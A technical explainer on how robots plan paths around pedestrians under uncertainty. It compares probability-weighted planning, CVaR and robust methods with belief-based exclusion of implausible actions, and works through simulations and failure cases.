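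A program could estimate a path's total risk more accurately by following each particle through the whole forecast and counting it once if it ever touches the robot. The share of particles that collide estimates the total risk without assuming how the risks at different moments are related. This is difficult to do for hundreds of candidate paths several times a second, and Trevisan and colleagues leave a cap on the whole path's risk to future work.

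### Putting a price on risk

Under a cap alone, any risk below the limit is free. With a 1 percent cap, a robot would choose a path with a 0.9 percent risk over a perfectly safe one that took a second longer. A planner can instead put a price on collisions and minimise the expected cost:

expected cost = C + λ · sum of P(collision at time t) over all t

C covers time and effort, and λ is the penalty for each moment spent in collision. If λ is 100 seconds, the robot accepts an extra 1 percent risk at one moment only if that saves more than a second. Trevisan and colleagues use a penalty as well as a cap, so their robot keeps reducing its risk even when that risk is already under 5 percent.

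In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) also combine the two, and include the robot's uncertainty about its own position. They simulated a long corridor without landmarks, where a robot gradually loses track of its position. In the densest crowd, their robot reached its goal in 78 percent of runs, compared with 50 percent for the planner by Trevisan and colleagues. These figures are not comparable with the 98 percent above, because here a run could count as a success despite a collision. Even in successful runs, the robot was within collision distance of somebody about 4 percent of the time.

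Better predictions don't always lead to much better plans. *A Lightweight Crowd Model for Robot Social Navigation* (2025) tested a planner that minimises the expected cost of crossing a predicted crowd. Across 80 plans, the predictions cut the error in the planner's cost estimates by about 30 percent, but reduced the actual cost of the routes only marginally.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

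A planner that minimises the expected penalty can accept a small chance of a very bad outcome. Suppose a shortcut carries a penalty of 10 in 95 percent of possible futures and 30 in the other 5 percent, while a detour always carries a penalty of 12. The shortcut's expected penalty is 11, so the planner will take it.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of futures. If α is 5 percent, the CVaR is 30 for the short cut and 12 for the detour, so a planner that minimises CVaR takes the detour. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) gives the standard definition, which goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

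CVaR_α(X) = lowest value, over all w, of w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / α

X is the uncertain cost and E is the average over all futures. The best choice of w is the cost at which the worst fraction of futures begins, and the other term adds the average excess beyond it. When α is 100 percent, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst outcome the model allows. CVaR can also reflect how severe a collision is, whereas a chance constraint counts a brushed sleeve and a head-on crash equally.

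Planners usually combine CVaR with a reward for getting somewhere. *RCSP* (2026) simulates a range of futures for each command u that the robot could carry out, and picks the command with the highest score:

J(u) = average progress towards the goal − λ · CVaR_α(risk)

Somebody has to choose α, and one value may not suit every situation. *DiffCVaR* (2026) notes that a fixed, cautious setting can make a robot too conservative in a dense crowd, and trains the robot to adjust the setting as it moves.

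In *DR2-MPPI*, Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026) tested a CVaR planner in a simulated roundabout where the other vehicles followed recorded paths. A planner with no measure of risk collided in all 100 runs. The CVaR planner collided in 52 runs, and a planner by Trevisan and colleagues that uses collision probabilities collided in 24. In a simulation with small drones, the CVaR planner did better than the Trevisan planner, with 47 collisions compared with 95.

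CVaR helped, but about half the runs still ended in a collision. One weakness was that the planner had only ten predicted positions for each vehicle at each moment, so the "worst 5 percent" was the worst of the ten. More samples can improve the estimate of the tail of the model's predicted distribution, but they can't correct errors in that distribution.

### Planning for the worst nearby distribution

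*Distributionally robust planning* allows for some error in the model's probabilities. The planner considers every distribution close to the model's and prepares for the worst of them. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) describes two ways to define "close". Some planners include every distribution with a particular mean and covariance. Others include every distribution within a *Wasserstein distance* ε of the model's. In its simplest form, this is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the model places a person at one spot with probability 1 and the person is actually 10 centimetres away, the Wasserstein distance is 10 centimetres.

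Beklaryan and colleagues apply this to CVaR. Their loss is the distance in metres by which the robot falls short of its required clearance. Searching through every nearby distribution would take too long, but they prove a simple upper limit:

highest CVaR_α(loss) within distance ε ≤ CVaR_α(loss) under the model + ε / α

The last term comes from supposing that an adversary may move the predicted positions by ε on average. The adversary does most harm by moving only the worst 5 percent of them towards the robot, each by 20 times ε. In the roundabout simulation, ε was 9.4 centimetres and α was 5 percent, so the robot added 1.88 metres to its required clearance, more than twice the length of the 80-centimetre vehicles.

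With this margin, the robot had no collisions in 100 runs. The ordinary CVaR planner also had none when Beklaryan and colleagues gave it the same 1.88 metres, so it was the margin that prevented the collisions. The robust planner had a lower average cost, 7.3 compared with 10.0, because it penalises risk along the path differently. The theory adds a rule for converting prediction error into metres of clearance.

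In five flights with real drones, the robust planner was the only one that never collided. None of the tests involved people. Beklaryan and colleagues chose ε by trying different values in each simulation until they found one that balanced safety and performance well. They say their results therefore have no statistical guarantee.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Chance constraints, expected cost and CVaR require the human model's distribution to be about right, and distributionally robust planning requires the true distribution to lie within ε of it. Serfling and colleagues point out that a cap on risk limits the actual risk only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when the planner predicts a 1 percent collision risk, a collision should follow about 1 percent of the time.

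Designers might hope to stay safe by making the predictions more uncertain, but this can backfire. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) uses a rule that turns a chance constraint into a minimum distance when the predicted position follows a bell curve. If the spread s is the same in every direction, the rule becomes:

d² ≥ 2s² · ln(A / (2π · s² · p))

Here d is the distance between the robot and the person's most likely position, and p is the cap. A is the area of a circle whose radius is the robot's radius plus the person's. The table shows the result for a 5 percent cap when both radii are 30 centimetres.

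| Spread of the prediction (s) | Distance the robot must keep (d) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.2 m |
| 1.0 m | 1.6 m |
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 1.8 m | 0.8 m |
| 1.9 m | none |

As uncertainty about the person's position grows, the robot at first keeps further away. Then the distance shrinks, and at a spread of 1.9 metres the robot may drive straight through the person's most likely position, because the probability is spread so thinly that no spot reaches 5 percent. Serfling and colleagues blame this effect, known as *probability dilution*, for a fall in their robot's success rate from 95 to 67 percent in one test.

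Enlarging ε doesn't make up for a missing goal either. Suppose the model for the two-goal room predicts that the person will walk directly to one of the listed goals, but they walk straight ahead to a third. After three seconds, they are 1.4 metres from both predicted positions, so ε has to be at least 1.4 metres to include the truth. With α at 5 percent, the formula then adds nearly 28 metres of clearance. The formula doesn't include walking speed, and this person can cover only 1.8 metres in three seconds.

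## How does a robot exclude implausible actions and treat the rest alike?

Exclusion only needs the human model to show which actions fall below the threshold, δ, whereas weighting predictions needs the probabilities themselves to be about right. Bansal and colleagues revised their method in *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (2020), which became a chapter of Bajcsy's thesis.

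This helps with the missing third goal because no single step the person takes toward it is unusual. Each step straight ahead only has to meet the threshold, however far into the future the robot predicts.

### Which headings survive?

The robot first averages the human model over its belief, as a weighting planner does, which gives each action a likelihood P(u | x, b). It then keeps the set U of actions that pass the threshold:

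U(x, b) = all actions u with P(u | x, b) ≥ δ

A heading can be any angle, so P here is a probability density, measured per radian (about 57 degrees). If the robot is certain of the person's goal and the spread is 45 degrees, walking straight at that goal has a density of 0.51 per radian, about 25 times a threshold of 0.02.

The two goals lie 45 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead. When the robot considers both goals equally likely, straight ahead has a density of 0.31 and a heading directly at either goal has 0.29. Straight backwards is three standard deviations from both goals and has a density of 0.006. The density falls below 0.02 beyond 147 degrees either side of straight ahead, so the robot excludes only a 67-degree wedge behind the person.

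If the belief in the left-hand goal rises to 90 percent, the wedge of excluded headings widens to 94 degrees and shifts toward the person's right. The robot keeps headings from 158 degrees left to 109 degrees right. A heading directly at the right-hand goal still has a density of 0.11, over five times the threshold. A robot certain of the left-hand goal would still give that heading a density of 0.069 and keep it.

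The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. Each percentage is the share of the full disc that the person could reach if the allowed headings never changed. This share includes places between the allowed headings, which the person can reach by zigzagging.

| δ (per radian) | Headings kept at even belief | Headings kept at 90% belief in the left-hand goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all (100%) | all (100%) |
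| 0.02 | 147° left to 147° right (96%) | 158° left to 109° right (90%) |
| 0.1 | 107° left to 107° right (68%) | 124° left to 50° right (46%) |
| 0.2 | 78° left to 78° right (37%) | 103° left to 21° right (21%) |
| 0.35 | none | 78° left to 8° left (5%) |

A threshold of 0.02 per radian therefore saves very little space. Bajcsy also used 0.02, without giving a unit, and got sets averaging about 45 percent of the full set. That threshold may have applied to something other than a density per radian, such as the probability of each heading on a fixed list. With 24 headings 15 degrees apart, a threshold of 0.02 per heading is equivalent to 0.076 per radian, and at even belief it excludes everything within about 65 degrees of straight back. A value of δ is hard to interpret unless the designer states what it measures.

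Another weakness of a fixed density threshold is that it can exclude everything the person could do. This happens in the last row of the table, where belief is even and no heading reaches 0.35. A vaguer model makes this worse. If the model assumes that people choose headings at random, every heading has a density of 0.16, so even a threshold of 0.2 excludes them all.

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, avoid both problems by keeping the central range of the predicted bell curve that contains a chosen share of the probability. They do this for each of a driver's controls, steering and acceleration. A 95 percent range always extends about two standard deviations either side of the average, whatever the units, so it widens as the prediction becomes less certain. The rule is harder to apply when the robot's belief is split between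 several possible human goals, because a single central range can include unlikely actions that lie between two likely ones.

### Why today's belief cannot filter later steps

The robot has to look several seconds ahead, so it needs a list of allowed actions for every future step. Reusing one list computed from its current belief is a shortcut that lets the imagined person pick a new intent at each step. Averaging over the goals at every step of a weighted forecast makes the same mistake.

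With a threshold of 0.1 and equal belief in both goals, the current list includes headings toward each goal. The shortcut therefore lets the imagined person walk toward the left-hand goal for two steps and then turn toward the right-hand one. But a robot that saw those two steps would be 98 percent sure of the left-hand goal. Walking toward the right-hand goal would then have a density of 0.077, which is below the threshold, so the robot would exclude the turn that the shortcut allows.

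Fixing the list of allowed headings can also discard walks that the robot ought to keep, which is more dangerous. With a threshold of 0.2 and 90 percent belief in the left-hand goal, the allowed headings stop at 21 degrees to the right, so a list fixed at that moment would permanently exclude walking straight at the right-hand goal. If the robot instead updates its belief after each step, the person can reach that heading through allowed steps. A step 20 degrees to the right lowers the belief in the left-hand goal to 79 percent. A step 30 degrees to the right is then allowed, and it lowers the belief to 49 percent. Walking straight at the right-hand goal now has a density of 0.29, which is above the threshold, so it is allowed too.

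So the list for each future step has to depend on the belief the robot would hold by then, which depends on the person's actions up to that step.

### Adding the belief to the state

Bansal and colleagues solve this by treating the robot's belief as part of the state that the person's actions change. The joint state is z = (x, b), where x is the person's position and b is the belief. Every imagined step moves both:

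dx/dt = f(x, u)

db(g)/dt = γ · (b⁺(g) − b(g)) + k(b(g))

Here b⁺(g) is the belief in goal g that Bayes' rule would give after seeing action u, and γ is the number of observations per second. The function k describes how the person's intent changes by itself.

Bayes' rule normally works in jumps, one for each observation, whereas reachability calculations of this kind need a smooth rate of change. Bajcsy derives the rate by considering a very short interval Δt. The chance that an observation arrives in that interval is γ · Δt, in which case the belief becomes b⁺. Otherwise it changes only through k. Averaging the two cases gives:

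b(g) after Δt = γ · Δt · b⁺(g) + (1 − γ · Δt) · (b(g) + Δt · k(b(g)))

Subtracting the old belief, dividing by Δt and letting Δt shrink to zero gives the equation for db/dt.

The smooth equation lags behind Bayes' rule. With two observations a second and a person walking straight at the left-hand goal, Bayes' rule raises the robot's belief that the person is heading there from 50 to 88 percent after half a second and to 98 percent after a second. The smooth equation gives 78 and 90 percent. This lag makes the predictor slower both to exclude a heading and to readmit one.

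If people never change their goals, k is zero. If they may, Bajcsy uses:

k(b(g)) = (1 − α) · (Δ(g) − b(g))

The number α measures how firmly people stick to a goal, and Δ(g) is the probability that they pick goal g when they choose again. The term steadily moves the belief towards Δ. It replaces tracking every possible sequence of goals separately, which is what made Bajcsy's exact weighting predictor so slow.

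The *belief-augmented reachable set* at a future time τ contains every joint state that the person's actions could produce by then, provided each action passes the threshold at the moment the person takes it:

R(τ) = all z that some sequence of actions reaches at time τ, with u in U(x, b) throughout

To compute this set, the robot starts from a small ball around the current position and belief and solves the same Hamilton-Jacobi equation as for the full forward reachable set, but takes the maximum only over the actions in U(x, b). In the two-goal room, the joint state has three dimensions, two for the position and one for the belief in the left-hand goal. The belief in the other goal is one minus that.

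A robot can collide with a person but not with a belief, so the final step keeps only the positions:

K(τ) = all positions x for which (x, b) is in R(τ) for some belief b

The prediction set K(τ) includes a position if any allowed walk ends there, whatever the robot would believe by that time.

These sets are usually larger than the ones a weighting planner would avoid, because the robot applies the exclusion threshold to each action separately. Bansal and colleagues point out that a series of moderately likely actions can lead somewhere very unlikely. For someone walking to the left-hand goal, a step 100 degrees off the direct line is about 12 times less likely than a direct step, and six such steps in a row are about 2.7 million times less likely than six direct ones. A weighting planner would ignore that walk, but a planner that uses exclusion with a threshold of 0.02 guards against it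 fully.

### What does the set guarantee?

The guarantee depends on a condition linking the real person to the robot's belief. Let g* be the person's true intent, which need not be on the robot's list. Bansal and colleagues require, for every action u:

if P(u | x, g*) ≥ δ, then P(u | x, b) ≥ δ

Any action that is likely enough for the real person must also be likely enough under the robot's belief. If this condition holds, according to the paper, the prediction set contains every position the person can reach by actions that are at least δ-likely for that person. The robot's belief only has to be good enough to sort actions into likely and unlikely, even if its probabilities are wrong.

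The condition can fail even when the human model is correct. With a threshold of 0.02, the likely-enough headings for someone walking to the left-hand goal range from 159 degrees left to 69 degrees right. A robot that considers both goals equally likely includes headings only up to 147 degrees left, so the condition fails for the remaining 12 degrees. This happens because the robot gives half its belief to the other goal, and those headings are almost impossible for someone walking there. In this example, the condition also fails at any other belief short of certainty.

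The averaging formula gives a weaker guarantee. If the true goal g* is on the list, the average is never less than b(g*) · P(u | x, g*), so the robot always keeps actions whose likelihood for the real person is at least δ / b(g*). If the belief in the true goal is 0.5 and the threshold δ is 0.02, the robot keeps every action whose likelihood for that person is at least 0.04. The guarantee covers fewer actions as the belief in the true goal falls towards zero.

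#### Does the condition survive later updates?

Bansal and colleagues state the condition for the belief at the moment of prediction, but the belief keeps changing during the forecast. This can cause problems when, for example, someone walks to the unlisted goal in the middle of the room. With the usual 45-degree spread, the headings that are likely enough to count reach 114 degrees either side of straight ahead. A robot with an even belief allows 147 degrees, so the condition holds at the start even though its list omits the goal.

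Now the person takes two steps directly towards the left-hand goal. Given their real aim, each step has a density of 0.31, 15 times the threshold. The robot's belief in the left-hand goal rises to 98 percent, and it allows headings only up to 77 degrees to the right. This excludes a 90-degree turn to the right, although that action has a density of 0.069 given the person's real aim, more than three times the threshold. So the condition can hold at the start of a forecast and fail two steps later.

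This matters less than it seems, because the robot avoids positions, not sequences of actions. The person would have ended up in the same place by turning right first and then taking the two steps left, and the robot allows the steps in that order. The original forecast therefore still contains the person's position, assuming the goals are far enough away that their directions stay nearly the same.

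Once the person has taken the two steps left and the robot replans, the order is fixed. The new set misses the right turn at first. If the robot makes one observation every half second, the person will be about 7 centimetres outside the set after the first step of the turn. After the second step, the distance shrinks to less than 2 centimetres, because even an allowed step to the right lowers the belief again and lets the imagined person turn further.

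A full proof would need the condition to hold for every belief that the person's actions could produce. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, build this requirement into a related method that excludes whole intents when the robot's belief in them gets too low. Their guarantee assumes that at every time step, the person's next action fits at least one intent the robot hasn't excluded. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, considers this assumption too strong in practice, because the robot's belief can lag behind events and designers can choose poor thresholds. In 20,000 simulated encounters with a deliberately deceptive pedestrian, the assumption failed in 475, of which 338 ended unsafely.

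### Setting the threshold too low or too high

At a threshold of zero, the robot excludes no actions, so the method becomes worst-case planning. The belief still changes during the calculation but doesn't affect the result.

Raising the threshold shrinks the set and brings it closer to what a weighting planner would avoid, but it also makes the robot depend more on its belief. Bansal and colleagues describe how a high threshold can reinforce an initial guess. If the robot initially favours the left-hand goal, it allows only actions that lead towards that goal, and those actions strengthen the imagined belief in it. With a threshold of 0.1 and an initial belief of 80 percent, their sets still spread towards both goals.

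The coffee spill from the first section shows how a high threshold can exclude the person's actual movement. By the time the person has gone round the spill, the robot assigns 94 percent probability to the left-hand goal. The person then turns and walks straight towards their real goal, on the right. With a threshold of 0.02, the robot allows that heading whatever it believes about the goal, so the turn stays inside its prediction set. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot allows only 19 degrees to the right at first. If it predicts in half-second steps, the person is about 25 centimetres outside the set after one second, more than half the width of a body, and almost as far outside half a second later.

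With a high threshold, the robot therefore plans confidently around the wrong goal again, which is the problem exclusion was meant to solve. Bansal and colleagues warn that setting δ too aggressively can make the predictions too optimistic, but give no rule for choosing δ.

### The price of tracking beliefs

Adding the belief to the state makes the computation much larger. With n possible intents, the robot needs n − 1 extra dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. On a grid with 100 points along each dimension, the two-goal room needs a million points, three goals need 100 million and four need 10 billion. One of the trials by Lu and colleagues had 21 goals, which would require 22 dimensions in total.

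Bajcsy notes that computation grows linearly with the length of the forecast but exponentially with the number of intents. The method therefore suits long forecasts with only a few possible goals. Hu puts the practical limit for grids at seven dimensions. For a person on a flat floor, that allows at most six goals and leaves no room for other details such as the person's speed.

Neural networks can handle problems with more dimensions because they don't need a grid. Nakamura and Bansal use one such solver, DeepReach, and Hu's simulated car uses a network for an 18-dimensional problem with nine possible goals and two types of road user. But a network only approximates the solution, so the guarantee no longer follows from the mathematics, and Hu has to test the result statistically.

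Another way to save computation is to exclude actions without inferring intent. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the car records how sharply a nearby driver has accelerated, braked and swerved, and finds the smallest ellipse that covers those actions. It then guards equally against every action inside the ellipse, and enlarges the ellipse to include any new action that falls outside it. This method needs no list of goals and adds no belief to the state.

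The drawback is that the car learns about a new kind of action only after the driver has taken it. Yang and colleagues say that designers can make the method compatible with worst-case analysis by including the worst-case actions from the start. But the ellipse never shrinks, so a car that starts with every possible action will keep guarding against all of them.

### A set cannot rank plans

Exclusion also discards information that a planner may need. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses the probabilities of the person's future positions, which matter in several robotic applications. It only records whether each position is in the prediction set. This works well if some route avoids the set, but if every route crosses it, the robot has no basis for choosing between them.

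Suppose the robot in the two-goal room can pass the person on the left or the right. Each route crosses the person's path to the goal on that side. The robot assigns a 90 percent probability to the person going to the left goal. If the robot passes on the same side as the person's goal, there is a 20 percent chance that the person will be in its way when it crosses their path. If it passes on the other side, the person will be well clear.

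| Route | Crosses the prediction set? | Chance of meeting the person |
|---|---|---|
| Left | yes | 0.9 × 20% = 18% |
| Right | yes | 0.1 × 20% = 2% |

A weighting planner with a 1 percent cap would also reject both routes, but it could report to an operator that the left-hand route is nine times riskier than the right-hand one. If the robot had to move, for example to clear a fire exit, it could take the right-hand route. A planner that has only the set of plausible actions cannot determine which route is riskier. If it broke the tie by choosing the shorter route, and that was the left-hand one, it would take the greater risk without any indication.

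Measuring how much of each route lies inside the set wouldn't solve this, because the person may be very unlikely to be in a long stretch and very likely to be in a short one. A designer could compute sets for several thresholds and prefer the route that first stops overlapping the set as δ rises. This ranks the routes roughly, but δ applies to the likelihood of single actions, not of a collision, and each extra threshold requires solving the problem again.

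The robot still has its belief, however, and can use it to compare plans. *Contingency planning* does this by giving the robot one plan for the next moment or two, followed by a separate branch for each possible intent. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, use the following cost for a car turning left at a junction while an oncoming driver may go straight on or turn:

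total cost = cost of the shared part + sum of b(g) · cost of the branch for g, over all goals g

The shared part of the plan has to avoid the driver's predicted paths to both goals, while each branch has to avoid only the paths to one goal. The robot weights the branches using its belief about which goal the driver has, because a prediction set alone doesn't include those weights.

The plan is safe only if the car has determined which branch to take by the time it reaches the branching point. Bajcsy and colleagues use the joint state of position and belief to compute how long that might take. For each goal, they allow the driver only actions that are reasonably likely for someone with that goal, then find the sequence of those actions that keeps the car below 90 percent confidence the longest. They set the branching time to the longer of the two results.

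In simulations that started with both goals considered equally likely, cars that used this computed branching time kept an average minimum gap of 0.55 metres from the other car. Cars that branched after a third of a second, a time chosen by rule of thumb, often collided. Cars that guarded against both goals throughout kept a slightly larger gap of 0.73 metres, but finished an average of 6.9 metres from their destination, compared with 3.4 metres for cars using the computed branching time.

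After the branch, though, the car protects itself against only one goal. If the driver's goal isn't on the list, the calculated time doesn't guarantee that the car will choose a safe branch.

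## Which approach does better when the model of the person is wrong?

Weighting and exclusion differ most when a person is going somewhere that isn't on the robot's list of goals. In the two-goal room, if someone walks straight ahead to the unlisted third place, the robot still considers the two listed goals equally likely under both methods, but the methods make very different predictions from that belief.

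### Likely steps, unlikely path

With the usual 45-degree spread, a single step straight ahead is only one standard deviation off the line to either goal. But a weighting planner predicts where the person will be after many steps, and it treats each step's deviation from the direct line as independent of the others. Independent deviations tend to cancel out, so over n steps the average heading varies much less than a single one:

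spread of the average heading = 45° / √n

Over 16 steps, the standard deviation of the average heading is about 11 degrees, so straight ahead is four standard deviations from the direction of either goal. Someone walking to the left-hand goal has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of averaging a heading that far to the right. The table shows how the prediction changes with the number of steps when the robot treats both goals as equally likely.

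| Steps | Spread of the average heading | Chance that it is within 5° of straight ahead | Chance that it is within 5° of the line to the left-hand goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 22.5° | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| 16 | 11.25° | 0.02% | 17% |
| 64 | 5.6° | less than one in a trillion | 31% |

Straight ahead is the most probable direction for a single step, but walking straight ahead for 16 steps in a row has almost no probability, even though each step is ordinary. The number of steps also depends on how finely the program divides time. If a designer halves the time step and keeps the 45-degree spread, the prediction gets narrower without any new information about the person.

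With exclusion, every step straight ahead easily passes a threshold of 0.02, whatever the robot believes about the two goals, so the person's whole path stays inside the prediction set. Bansal and colleagues found that their set still contained the positions straight ahead at a threshold of 0.2.

Part of the trouble with weighting here comes from assuming that each step's deviation is independent of the others. Real deviations persist. Someone walking 45 degrees to the right of a listed goal because they are going somewhere else will be off by about the same amount on their next step. A weighting planner could allow for this by drawing one deviation for each simulated walker and keeping it for the whole forecast. The chance of a path within 5 degrees of straight ahead would then stay at 5.4 percent, however many steps the forecast had.

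Assuming independence also makes the predicted walker too slow. Someone who weaves with a 45-degree spread gets only 73 centimetres closer to a distant goal for every metre they walk. A person who walks in a straight line gets ahead of the prediction, so a weighting planner can mispredict their position even if their goal is on its list.

### Forty-nine simulated walks

Bajcsy compared the methods on 49 simulated walks. In every walk, the robot's model included two goals, weighted equally at the start, and a 45-degree spread. The exclusion threshold was 0.02.

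Bajcsy scored the predictions on accuracy and conservatism at every time step and averaged the scores over each walk. A prediction counts as accurate only if it contains the person's real position at every moment up to the horizon. A good predictor should have high accuracy and low conservatism. Worst-case planning always scores 100 percent on both because it covers the whole reachable set.

In the first 35 walks, the person headed for a listed goal but took a more direct or less direct path than the robot assumed. Bajcsy tested five levels of directness, from a perfectly straight walk to almost random headings, with seven starting positions for each. Exclusion stayed highly accurate at all five levels. Its predicted sets covered about 45 percent of the full reachable set, roughly twice as much as the sets predicted by weighting.

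Exclusion copes with a random walker even though the walker regularly steps straight backwards, which the robot has ruled out. Random steps mostly cancel, so the walker stays near the starting point. The prediction set includes that area because a person could also stay there by zigzagging between allowed headings. Weighting places most of the probability further towards the goal.

The next seven walks went in a straight line to goals that weren't on the robot's list. In the last seven, the person walked to the right-hand goal but had to go round an obstacle missing from the robot's map. Weighting became less accurate as the person's behaviour departed further from the model, either because the unlisted goal was further from the listed ones or because the detour was wider. Exclusion remained more accurate than weighting. In one of the obstacle walks, the robot's belief shifted sharply towards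 the wrong goal as the person went round, yet the exclusion set still contained the person's whole path.

These scores measure the accuracy of predictions rather than how often the robot collides with someone, and Bajcsy calls them a proxy for how safe and efficient a robot's plan would be. A forecast that misses the person by a centimetre in its last moment counts as inaccurate, just like one that misses by a metre from the start. A robot that keeps some clearance would avoid a collision despite the first error, but perhaps not the second.

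*A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction*, the method's published version, describes the resulting robot plans as not overly conservative, but that depends on the size of the room. If the 45 percent figure held at the six-second horizon of the TurtleBot trials, the robot would have to avoid about 18 square metres of floor for one slow walker, compared with 41 for worst-case planning and about 9 for weighting. A hall has space for that, unlike a corridor or a small office.

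### The TurtleBot demonstration

Bajcsy also tested the unlisted middle goal with a real pedestrian. The TurtleBot had to reach a point behind where the pedestrian started, so its most direct route led towards the person along the middle of the room.

With weighting, the robot kept predicting that the pedestrian would turn towards one of the two listed goals. This left a gap between the predicted paths where the pedestrian was actually walking, and the robot and the pedestrian collided. Replanning didn't help, because the robot kept treating both goals as equally likely and repeated the error in every new forecast.

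When the robot excluded implausible actions, it changed course early and reached its goal without touching the pedestrian. Worst-case planning also avoided a collision, but only by driving the robot out of the test area.

This shows that the predicted failure can happen in a real room, with real sensors and a robot that replans. It is little evidence of how often the failure would happen, because the theory already predicted that weighting would fail in this layout, and the robot's route ran straight through the gap. If the robot had crossed the room further to one side, the same bad prediction might have done no harm.

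### Did exclusion win by guarding more space?

Exclusion has an advantage because it covers twice as much space. Bajcsy notes that when the person's goal is fixed, the weighted set always lies inside the exclusion set. If that held throughout the simulations, exclusion could not have been less accurate on any walk, because anyone inside the weighted set would also be inside the exclusion set.

The difference in size comes partly from how Bajcsy set the cut-offs. The weighting predictor kept the most likely 1 − δ of the person's future states, or 98 percent for a δ of 0.02. But δ is a cut-off on the likelihood of a single action, while the 98 percent is a share of the probability over positions, so using the same δ for both methods does not make them equally cautious.

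A designer can lower the weighting cut-off until the two sets are the same size. If both cut-offs are zero, both methods become worst-case planning. Above zero, the comparison depends on which positions each method adds first as its cut-off falls.

The two-goal room shows roughly what matching the sizes would do. In a two-second forecast of 16 steps, a person walking straight ahead covers 1.2 metres. With a 98 percent cut-off, the weighted set is two separate patches, one towards each goal, and the person ends up about 35 centimetres outside both. If the designer lowers the cut-off until the set covers 45 percent of the disc, the patches merge and the person ends up just over 10 centimetres outside, while an exclusion set of the same size contains the person.

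In this example, making the sets equally large removes about two thirds of the error, and the robot's normal clearance might well cover the rest. Exclusion still has the better-shaped set, but its advantage is much smaller than the original comparison suggests. Bajcsy's simulations did not include a weighted predictor of matching size, so they don't establish how the two approaches would compare over all 49 walks.

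Matching the sizes would be awkward in practice, though. The weighted set has to keep more than 99.99 percent of the probability to cover 45 percent of the disc, and a designer who thinks in terms of a 1 or 5 percent risk has no reason to choose that figure. The set's boundary is also hard to compute by sampling, because usually none of the 8,192 walks in a forecast like that of Lu and colleagues will end outside it.

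The comparison also lacks a simpler baseline, such as a robot that ignores goals and only rules out turns of more than 85 degrees from a person's current heading. Its prediction set would also cover about 45 percent of the disc. The set would contain every straight walk at a steady speed, so after observing the first step, the robot would get a perfect score on all seven unlisted goals. For those walks, the tested robot may have needed little more from its intent model than a rough sense of the person's direction. An intent model is more useful where people turn, such as at a junction between corridors, but the unlisted-goal tests contained no turns.

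The samples are also small. A method that succeeded on seven walks out of seven could still have a true failure rate as high as 35 percent on walks of that kind, at the 95 percent confidence level. Bajcsy made up the walks to cover a range of errors, so they don't show how often each error occurs among real people.

Bajcsy leaves to future work a user study of how the predictor affects people's comfort when a robot passes close by. People might like a robot that gives them more room, or they might find it irritating to share a corridor with one that keeps swerving.

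### How exclusion fails

Exclusion protects people only while their actions pass the threshold. In the two-goal room, someone who remembers their keys and turns straight round does something the robot has excluded. The table shows how far outside the prediction set that person would be after one second if the robot initially considered both goals equally likely and the allowed headings stayed fixed.

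| δ (per radian) | Headings allowed either side of straight ahead | Distance outside the set after 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 147° | 10 cm |
| 0.1 | 107° | 42 cm |
| 0.2 | 78° | 72 cm |

With a low threshold, the error is small because an imagined person can get most of the way back by zigzagging. With a threshold of 0.2, the whole set lies in front of the person, which would be dangerous if the robot were a cart following someone down a corridor. Weighting has the same problem, since a step straight backwards is very improbable under the model whichever goal the person has.

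#### When the model is too sure of itself

Exclusion passed the missing-goal test partly because a 45-degree spread is loose. Suppose a designer finds from measurements that people in the building walk quite directly, and reduces the spread to 10 degrees. Straight ahead is now 4.5 standard deviations from each listed goal, with a density of about 0.0001 per radian. Even a threshold of 0.02 excludes it, and the robot makes the same mistake as with weighting. In this room, exclusion starts making this mistake when the spread falls to about 15 degrees.

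Excluding implausible actions can become less safe around people who behave unusually when the model gets better at predicting ordinary behaviour. This risk applies to neural networks because their training rewards confident predictions about the behaviour in their data.

In a driving simulation by Nakamura and Bansal, a robot car applied exclusion to the output of Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts other drivers' steering and acceleration from the road layout and how nearby vehicles have been moving. When another driver made a U-turn at a junction, the prediction set didn't include the manoeuvre, and the robot car recognised it too late to avoid a crash. In a second version, the car widened its predictions when the driver's actions fit the network's predictions poorly. It then detected the danger two seconds earlier and stopped before the stop line.

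#### When the situation changes partway

An action can also fall below the threshold partway through a walk. As the person approaches the unlisted place between the two goals, the directions of the goals swing outwards, from 45 degrees off the person's path at the start to 90 degrees at the end. Walking straight on therefore looks less and less like walking to either goal. With a threshold of 0.02, the robot allows it all the way, but with a threshold of 0.2, the robot excludes it once the goals are more than 61 degrees off, about 45 percent of the way along. After that, an imagined person can continue along the middle only by zigzagging, which is slower than the real person's walk.

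The high threshold would therefore pass a test run only at the start of this walk, so designers have to test a threshold at every point where the robot might make a prediction.

#### When the belief is wrong

In the examples so far, the person's actions looked unlikely under either goal. Exclusion can also fail when the robot settles on the wrong intent, as it did in the coffee-spill example with a threshold of 0.2.

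A person can also make the robot's inference harder on purpose. In Hu's simulation, a car must infer whether somebody crossing the road is a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8. The car discards either possibility when its probability falls below 20 percent. Hu trained a simulated opponent to cause accidents, and the opponent learned to move in ways that kept the two probabilities close to equal.

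When the car considers a pedestrian and a rider equally likely, it guards against both, so an even belief is not dangerous in itself. This leaves the car less room to move but covers what the person can actually do. If the car wrongly rules out the rider, it is prepared for someone moving at 2 metres per second and could meet someone moving at 8 metres per second.

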